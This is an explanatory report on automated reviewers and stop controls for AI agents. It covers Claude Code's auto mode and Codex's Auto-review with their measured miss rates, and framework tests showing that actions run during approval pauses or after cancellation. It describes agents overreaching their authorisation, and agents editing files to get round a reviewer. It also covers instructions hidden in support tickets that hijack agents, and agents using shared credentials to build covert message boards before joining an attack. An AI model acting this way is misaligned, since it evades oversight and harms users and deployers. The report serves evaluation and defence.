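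If Anthropic's server reviews an action but returns no verdict, Claude Code refuses the action. This is more cautious than its default when the sandbox can't start. In an unattended run, the agent has nobody to ask about a blocked action, so it carries on without taking it.

Users can also set limits in conversation, for example by telling Claude not to push code until they have looked at it. The reviewer enforces such a limit only while the message remains in the conversation, so the limit can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that must never happen.

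### The March tests

In March 2026, when auto mode was new, Anthropic tested it on 10,000 real tool calls from its own employees' sessions. Auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions. Anthropic also tested it on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user had authorised, and it missed 17% of them, or about nine.

The second, slower review explains both results. The fast filter alone would have missed only 6.6% of the overreaching actions, but it would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. Out of 200 harmless calls, it would have blocked 17, compared with about one when the second review is included. Anthropic accepted missing more overreaching actions in return for far fewer interruptions.

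With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The test also excludes overreach that nobody noticed, because Anthropic found the cases in sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a pull request), and the reviewer would treat this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic tried changing the reviewer's instructions, but the drawbacks of each change outweighed the benefits. It described auto mode as a substantial improvement on bypass mode, but arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action.

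*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder, independent test of how auto mode handles unclear permission. Its 128 tasks left the target, scale or risk of an action ambiguous. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far. More than a third of all actions were edits to project files, which skip the reviewer. Among the 160 actions the reviewer did check, it missed 70% of the excessive ones and blocked 32% of the acceptable ones.

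Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they chose unusually ambiguous tasks. They scored the reviewer against correct answers rather than against people, who might also have done badly. The more worrying finding is that agents in the test sometimes edited a file to get the same effect as a command the reviewer would have checked. Anthropic exempts file edits from review because programmers can undo them later.

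### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic compared the reviewer with people in an experiment it published in August. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on a coding project. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved it. Anthropic reports that testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

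Anthropic also published how often only one of the two caught the danger, from which we can work out the rest.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

If the testers and auto mode had both reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943, only six more than auto mode stopped alone. The testers caught about 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, so asking people this inattentive to check auto mode's work would add almost nothing.

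The gap is too large to dismiss, but there are several reasons to doubt it would be as large at work. Anthropic was studying its own product. The testers had no stake in the project, and some may have reasoned that a command in a test environment couldn't hurt anyone. They knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful, but they didn't know the experiment was about approvals. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in this experiment, which matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

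Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after at least 50 prompts. The drop supports the idea that people tire, but even fresh testers let about five out of six through. Either they couldn't tell that the commands were dangerous or they had never intended to read the prompts. Fewer prompts would not help much in either case.

People did far better in Yan's study, blocking about 60% of the excessive actions when every action needed their approval. The reliability of human approval varies, so there is no single level that an automated reviewer has to beat.

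### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model rated how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

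These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs in all sessions. Suppose users ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions. At Anthropic's rates, 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions would contain serious harm, so auto mode would be slightly worse. If the systems instead flagged 1,000 sessions in each mode, the totals would be 63 and 24, and auto mode would be much better. Anthropic doesn't say which case is closer to the truth.

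Users also chose their own mode at the time. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, told Anthropic that he switches out of auto mode when he works on production infrastructure and checks each tool call by hand. If many people do this, manual sessions will include more of the work that can cause serious harm, and manual approval will look worse than it is. The 25% gain in pull requests is also weaker evidence because users chose their own mode.

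The model that rated the sessions is another possible source of error. It had to judge whether the user had asked for each action, which is what the reviewer most often got wrong in March. If the rating model made the same mistakes, it would have counted some of the harm that auto mode let through as requested by the user.

Anthropic hired outside companies for two further tests. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the reviewer with synthetic cases and suggested improvements. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, and the improvement extended to attacks Anthropic had never had access to. Trajectory Labs tried to hijack agents through planted instructions. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But the result is much stronger evidence about the models than about the reviewer, because the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models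 in bypass mode was only 0.09%, which would mean less than one success in 720 attempts.

### When the reviewer asks a person

Some companies might prefer a reviewer that refers suspicious actions to a person. Yan tested this design with 44 people. A model checked all 18 actions in a simulated day, allowed eight and referred the other ten to the user. Those ten included all seven actions that went beyond the user's request.

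The model found every excessive action, but users then approved 46% of them. Users who were asked to approve every action let through 40% of the excessive ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The model reduced the number of prompts from 18 to 10, but people weren't noticeably more careful with the remaining ones.

Blocking all ten actions would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the 11 actions needed to do what the user had asked. Claude Code's auto mode mostly blocks, which suits programming because the agent can often find another way to finish the task. An assistant blocked from booking the requested taxi may have no good alternative.

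### Codex's Auto-review

OpenAI introduced an automated reviewer for its coding agent Codex in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that Codex normally works in a sandbox and must request approval for anything outside it. Auto-review sends those requests to a separate agent instead of the user.

In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Manual approval would have interrupted people for each of the other 720. The automated reviewer approved 713 of them and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

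Auto-review thus approved 99% of requests, a higher share than Claude Code's users approve. The products and requests differ, but this is another sign that a high approval rate alone doesn't prove a reviewer is careless.

In OpenAI's safety tests, Auto-review refused 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overreached. OpenAI used synthetic cases because its real traffic contained few dangerous actions, and it didn't publish how people performed on the same cases. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled Auto-review, and that it never checks what an agent does inside the sandbox.

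Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs to run tests that included Codex. Attacks on Codex succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with Auto-review. Some of that improvement may come from the sandbox, which full access removes. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

OpenAI has been slower to make its reviewer the default. In May 2026, Codex still sent approval requests to the user unless someone changed a setting, according to *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent* (2026), though that may have changed by December. But OpenAI's *Securing persistent agents like OpenClaw at OpenAI* lists Auto-review among the controls on the company's own long-running agents.

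### Who answers for an action nobody approved?

The developer Simon Willison doubts that AI can reliably protect against planted instructions, because a model may not give the same answer every time. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports that he would rather have the operating system restrict the agent's access to files and network connections. He also points out that auto mode lets an agent install the software packages a project lists, even though an attacker may have tampered with one of them.

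Resilient Cyber replies that many programmers would otherwise use bypass mode, so even a reviewer that misses one in six dangerous actions is a big improvement. It recommends using both the reviewer and fixed limits. This is sensible because they fail in different ways. A sandbox can stop a tampered package from reaching files elsewhere on the computer, and a reviewer can detect an action that the sandbox permits but the user didn't ask for.

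Accountability would remain a problem even if the automated reviewer made fewer mistakes than people. If auto mode let an agent delete a customer's records, the deployer would still bear most of the responsibility under the platforms' terms. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," Kunsman says. But none of the deployer's staff would have made the decision to delete the records.

If a person had approved the deletion, the deployer could ask them why, then retrain them or take away their access. Auto mode leaves less to examine. The fast filter gives only a one-word answer when it allows an action, and if the reviewer blocks an action, in most sessions it gives only the name of the rule it applied.

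Human approval often leaves no better record than automated review, because when people approve by reflex, an investigator can learn who approved an action but not why. People may also feel in control while providing little protection. All three groups in Yan's study reported a similar sense of control, although the group that wrote its own rules blocked the least overreach.

A person may still know things the reviewer can't. In another of Anthropic's examples, a user told an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name on a shared computing cluster. The user would know whether the job was theirs, but the reviewer has only the conversation, so the best it can do is block the action. Human judgement is probably most useful in cases like this, when an action is clearly dangerous and it is unclear whether the user authorised it.

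Some customers Anthropic presents as success stories divide the work roughly this way. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all his coding but checks each action when Claude reviews a colleague's code. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health configured the reviewer not to approve messages to other people. Wu and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement, in which low-risk actions run automatically, risky ones need approval and some are never allowed. They also suggest that teams agree on these limits, because developers' habits differ so much.

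A flaw in auto mode can also affect everyone who uses it on the same day, while a tired programmer endangers only one project. But Anthropic can correct the flaw for all users at once, as it did after Apollo's tests, and no one can do the same for programmers' fatigue.

For routine programming, the published results suggest that an automated reviewer works better than a person who approves requests out of habit. They don't include a comparison with an attentive person who has to judge only a few important actions.

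### From option to default

Auto mode went from an option to the default on every plan in about six months.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| March | Anthropic introduces auto mode as an option |
| June | Users can run it through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms |
| 14 August | It becomes the default for new sessions on individual and team plans |
| By 28 September | It becomes the default on all plans and cloud platforms |
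| 22 October | Anthropic announces that most other Claude apps will follow within a week on individual and team plans |

Anthropic delayed the change for enterprise and cloud customers so their administrators could review it, and in August it expected the delay to last about a month. *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) described the new default by 28 September, a little over six weeks after individual users got it. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), checked against the software on 12 November, confirms that the new default applies to interactive sessions on every plan.

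Administrators can still turn auto mode off, and people who had already chosen another mode keep it. Sessions start with manual approval in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law. This fits the view that outside requirements shape controls, although here the more cautious default is human approval. Scripts that run Claude Code without a user also start in manual mode, and Claude Code refuses any action that would need approval unless the script's owner has arranged for it in advance.

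Under the new default, programmers who want prompts have to find the setting that restores them. Vonk (2026) had chosen auto mode months earlier and accepted the risk, but notes in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* that a default also applies to people who never thought about it. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, but someone who never noticed the new default is unlikely to know that.

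### A trial on real work

A large deployer could resolve much of the dispute by randomly assigning its programmers to one of three groups for several months. The first group would approve actions by hand, the second would use the automated reviewer, and the third would use the reviewer but also have a person approve a few kinds of action, such as changes to production systems and messages to customers. All three would keep the same sandbox, backups and deny rules.

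The main result should be the number of serious, unrequested harms per 1,000 sessions, counting all sessions and not only flagged ones. Outside experts would judge the harm without knowing which group it came from. The trial should also record how much work each group finished and how often mistaken blocks delayed its work.

Such a trial would have to be large because serious harm is rare. If harm occurred in 0.5% of manual sessions, the trial would need about 9,400 sessions per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of that rate. A company with 500 programmers who each ran four sessions a day could complete 28,200 sessions in three working weeks. In practice it would need longer, because one person's sessions tend to resemble each other. If harm occurred in only 0.05% of sessions, the trial would need ten times as many.

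Anthropic may already have the data for an easier test. Between 14 August and late September, auto mode was the default for team customers but not for enterprise customers. Anthropic could compare how the rate of harm changed in each group over those weeks. The date of the switch didn't depend on any user's preference, so the comparison would avoid much of the self-selection in Anthropic's earlier figures. However, enterprise customers may not let Anthropic study their sessions.

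The third group in the randomised trial would matter most to the argument over accountability. If its approvers refused harmful actions that the automated reviewer had allowed, and could explain why, deployers would have good reason to keep human approvers. If they approved nearly everything, the company would be paying them only to have a person's name in the log.

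## Whether a stop control stops the agent

A person's or model's refusal of an action only helps if the software holds the action until the answer arrives. Most products in the AI Agent Index have a documented stop control, but the documentation doesn't show whether the control works.

Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six open-source frameworks as they stood in July. A weakness in one framework can reach many products. Each framework broke at least one of four promises that a user would probably take for granted:

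- While the agent waits for approval, none of its controlled actions takes effect.
- An action that a person rejects never happens.
- Resuming after a pause does not repeat an action.
- Once the software reports a cancellation or an expired time limit, nothing more takes effect.

Khan counts an action as having happened once the tool can no longer take it back, such as when it hands over an email for delivery. A cancelled program that keeps calculating without changing anything outside itself therefore passes the test. The tests used small programs without a language model, so the results depend only on the framework. Khan defined failure in advance and reproduced every result in at least three computing environments.

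| Framework and version | Did another action take effect during an approval pause? | Did an earlier action repeat after resuming? | Did an action take effect after cancellation? | Did an action take effect after a time limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes, on a separate thread | Yes |
| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 0.14.23 | Yes | No | Yes, on a separate thread | No |
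| Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0 | Yes | No | Yes, on a separate thread | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | Yes | No | Yes, on a separate thread | No |
| CrewAI 1.15.1 | No approval before actions | Not tested | Yes, on a separate thread | Yes, and the error appeared only afterwards |

CrewAI had no approval pause to test because it asks for a person's feedback only after a tool has run. LangGraph.js is the JavaScript version of LangGraph, so the five failures during approval come from four separate designs.

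### A pause that holds only one action

Suppose a customer asks the retailer for a refund on a cracked kettle. The model's response contains two tool calls: a $60 refund, which needs a supervisor's approval, and an email saying the refund is on its way, which needs no approval. The framework holds the refund but sends the email. The supervisor then rejects the refund, but the customer already has an email promising it.

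This failure occurred in all five frameworks that let a supervisor approve an action before it runs. Answering faster would not help the supervisor, because the framework runs both calls in the same step and finishes it before anyone can respond.

Khan also generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, each with one approval pause. All 577 actions that ran in the same step as the pause took effect before the decision. The 363 actions that came after the approval on the same path did not, and neither did the 331 parallel actions due in later steps. The refund would therefore have waited. The retailer could also hold back the email by sending it only after approval, but its developers would have to notice that the two actions depend on each other.

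### How often this happens

Khan tested whether real models trigger the failure by having four of them attempt three tasks 100 times each and running the results through LangGraph. An action took effect during the approval pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these, Llama 3.3 for 56, Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26 and DeepSeek's model for none.

The 18% failure rate shows how often these models requested a risky action together with harmless lookups on Khan's tasks, not what share of actions waiting for approval run without it. Khan chose tasks that had led models to combine requests in this way. Whenever a model did so, the test put the approval pause on one branch and the risky action on another, and LangGraph let the action through every time.

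The failure was almost entirely hidden in τ-bench, an independent benchmark of customer service tasks for shops and airlines. GPT-4o and Claude usually looked up information in parallel, then made changes one at a time. Of the 71 batches of tool calls that included a change, none also included a lookup. GPT-4o requested several changes together in nine of its 52 such batches, and Claude never did.

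The task may matter more than how cautious the model is. Khan gave GPT-4o five jobs that each required two changes, such as releasing a program and announcing it. The model requested both at once in all 500 runs. Khan chose these jobs because they needed two changes, but people might well give an agent such work. The reference solutions for 45 of τ-bench's 115 retail tasks also contain at least two changes.

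An attacker can trigger the failure. When Khan hid an instruction in a support ticket, GPT-4o requested a refund alongside lookups in 95 of 100 runs, compared with seven for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none for Gemini 3.5 Flash. All 121 such refunds across the four models tested went through during the pause. None of these models is among the strongest available now, and newer ones may bundle their requests more or less often.

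### Actions that repeat after a pause

Suppose one step in the retailer's workflow sends the customer a $10 voucher and then asks a supervisor to approve a refund. Whether the supervisor approves or rejects the refund, LangGraph then restarts the step from the beginning, so the customer gets a second voucher.

LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, documents this behaviour and advises developers to put such actions after the pause, move them to a separate step or make them safe to repeat. In the developers' forum thread *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, Anthony asked whether a step could check if it was being resumed, and the reply was that LangGraph has no supported way to do this.

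LlamaIndex, Microsoft and OpenAI avoid the problem by saving completed work and reusing it when the agent resumes.

### Work that continues after a stop

Frameworks often run a tool on a separate thread, which runs alongside the main program. When someone cancels the agent, the framework may stop waiting for the thread without stopping it. If the tool is making a payment, the supervisor could see that the run has been cancelled, and the payment could still go through a few seconds later.

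Khan found this failure in all five Python frameworks. Khan also tested tools designed to be interruptible in three of them, and those tools stopped properly. The same kind of tool kept running in LangGraph.js, so whether cancellation works can depend on how a developer wrote the tool and in which programming language.

Time limits varied more. OpenAI's kit rejects a time limit on a tool it cannot interrupt, which at least warns the developer. CrewAI kept the caller waiting past the limit until the work finished, then reported a timeout. LangGraph's Python version and Microsoft's framework had no built-in time limit for a whole run, so Khan set one in the surrounding program.

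*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) reports a similar failure in Crewroom, Joshi's own agent software. When someone interrupted a 30-second command, the software immediately reported "aborted before completion", but the command ran to the end in all three trials. A supervisor who believes such a false message has no reason to try another way of stopping the command.

### Bug reports and later versions

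Users have also encountered some of these problems. Khan found 13 reports in the public bug trackers for LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex. Six were about repeated work, five about several approval pauses at once, and two about work that continued after a stop.

None of the reports describes an action taking effect while someone was deciding whether to approve another, so the evidence for that failure comes from Khan's own tests. Users may not notice it, because an email sent too early looks like any other email.

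By July, LangGraph's maintainers had partly fixed how it handles pauses and closed three related bugs, but one maintainer's broader request was still open.

Several frameworks have released new versions since then. *Airlock*, a November paper on containing faults among several agents (unrelated to the sandbox of the same name), reviews the stop controls in some of them:

- In version 0.24.0 of OpenAI's kit, cancellation still does not stop a tool that cannot be interrupted.
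- In LangGraph 1.2.16, a tool call may already have started by the time someone cancels the run.
- CrewAI 1.15.28 has no cancel function, though developers can add a check before each tool call.

LangChain's documentation still says that a resumed step starts over. The *Airlock* review relies on documentation and released code and does not repeat Khan's tests, so it cannot show whether the frameworks have fixed the failure with parallel actions.

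### SoundGate

Khan's proposed repair, SoundGate, is a separate program that checks every action before it reaches the outside world. It holds actions that need approval and refuses those a person has rejected. It also blocks repeats of the same action within a run and all further actions from a cancelled run. The framework may still lose track of a thread, but that thread can't send a payment unless SoundGate releases the payment.

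A supervisor who cancelled at the twelfth of the forty refunds would block the other twenty-eight, even if the agent's program kept requesting them. When Khan repeated the 1,200 live runs with SoundGate, no action took effect during a pause.

SoundGate adds little delay. In 20 τ-bench episodes, it added about 1 ms per change and released all 20 legitimate changes. Saving its decisions so that they survive a crash raised the median delay to 7–11 ms in most of Khan's load tests. The basic connecting code is 22 lines in Python and 42 in JavaScript.

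Finding every tool that can change something is harder, because SoundGate can't control actions that don't pass through it. On Linux, an administrator can block all the agent's other network connections, so a forgotten tool produces an error instead of acting unchecked. Local files and other channels need separate restrictions.

Developers must also give each action a stable name, because SoundGate would treat a refund repeated under a new name as a new refund. If SoundGate goes down, actions that depend on it stop, which is sensible for payments but could be inconvenient for a busy help desk. Khan designed both the tests and the repair, so an independent trial would be valuable.

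### Did the frameworks promise any of this?

Makers could object that they never made such strong guarantees. Khan accepts that the four promises are implied by the controls' names and documentation, and leaves it to the maintainers to say which failures are bugs. Running actions in parallel is also useful, because a company running dozens of agents would not want one pending approval to stop them all.

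Khan also tested Temporal, a system for running long tasks reliably. Temporal avoided repeating completed actions, but parallel actions still took effect during a pause, and some work continued after cancellation or a time limit. Temporal's documentation explains that a task's code has to respond to a cancellation request, and it does not suggest that waiting for an answer on one branch will pause the others.

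The objection is reasonable for repeated actions in LangGraph, because the documentation warns developers about them. It is weaker for parallel actions, because LangChain's guide says an interrupt pauses "graph execution" but does not warn that another branch may act during the pause. Even a clear warning to developers would not help a supervisor who clicks "reject" and reasonably believes the agent has stopped.

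### Delegated work and live credentials

An agent that has passed work to other agents is harder to stop. In one of the tests in *Airlock*, a planning agent gives a household assistant a schedule with a wrong entry, and the assistant uses the schedule to control a lamp. When the warning came late and nobody intervened, 13 wrong commands followed. Blocking the planner's output did not reduce that number, because the assistant had already read the schedule. Stopping both agents protected the lamp but left users without an assistant.

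Stopping agents that give each other tasks through the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol involves a similar choice. Cancelling only the agent responsible for a faulty output prevented further harm in 12 of 42 runs. Cancelling every agent prevented it in all 42 but saved none of the unfinished work that the fault had put at risk.

The *Airlock* system records which agents have read which outputs, so it can stop the affected work and leave the rest running. It prevented further harm in all 42 runs and kept most of the healthy work, but the test setup identified the faulty output for it. In a stress test with 63 agents, its records arrived too slowly, and it prevented further harm in only one of 22 runs.

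A request to cancel may not stop the agent or service that receives it. A2A's documentation says that success "is not guaranteed", and under the Model Context Protocol the receiver "is not obligated to actually stop the work".

If an agent's credentials still work after a stop, the same behaviour can start again. Before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, agents that were supposed to be isolated had used shared credentials for a software store to exchange messages. *Airlock* reports that the messaging resumed after the experiments were halted and the store was wiped. Within two days, newly started agents had built another message board. About 1,200 agents used it, and about 700 of them later joined the attack.

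To stop such a group completely, an administrator would also have to prevent new agents from getting the same access.

### What a buyer can see

A buyer comparing two platforms is unlikely to notice these differences. Both makers can truthfully say that customers can cancel an agent, and both stop buttons will probably work in a sales demonstration, which is unlikely to include cancelling an agent halfway through a payment. The AI Act's future requirement for a stop control may not help either if assessors check only that the button exists.

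Suppose one maker spends $200,000 to ensure that nothing takes effect after a cancellation, while its competitor spends the same amount on a feature that customers can see. The first maker has a safer product but will struggle to charge more for it. To explain the improvement, it might also have to admit that earlier versions did not always stop.

Customers may not learn about the difference after buying, either. Khan points out that someone who rejects one action may never discover that another has already happened, or may blame the tool. Makers therefore face less pressure from complaints than they would if the failure were obvious.

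Framework makers still have some reason to improve their stop controls. Three of the frameworks Khan tested already avoid repeating completed work, perhaps because this also helps an agent recover from a crash. Expert buyers can examine open-source frameworks themselves, but most customers are unlikely to, so a maker will probably gain few sales by improving its stop controls.

### A public test of stopping

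An independent test could show how well stop controls work. It could start from the procedure Joshi describes, in which a tester presses stop before a request reaches the model, while the reply is arriving, while an approval request is open, while a tool is working and during the wait before a retry. After each stop, the tester checks that no new tool call starts, no process is still running and the software accurately reports what happened.

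A test for comparing platforms should also include Khan's parallel actions, work delegated to another agent and credentials that remain valid after the stop. The agents could act on a server the tester controls, so the tester would not have to trust the platform's report. This would also work for hosted products, which Khan excluded because outsiders cannot examine their software while it runs. For each version, the tester would publish how many actions took effect after the stop and how long the last one took to arrive.

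Some failures depend on exact timing, so the tester would have to repeat each stop many times. Joshi recommends thirty repetitions for some stages, but if a fault affects one stop in a hundred, thirty trials would miss it about 74% of the time. With 300 trials, the tester would miss it about 5% of the time.

Makers would probably adjust their products to pass a public test. This is less of a problem than with many benchmarks, because if the tester keeps varying the tasks, the easiest way to pass may be to make the stop control work. Large buyers don't have to wait for such a test. Khan's framework tests need neither a language model nor a paid account, so a buyer could run them on an open-source framework before signing a contract.
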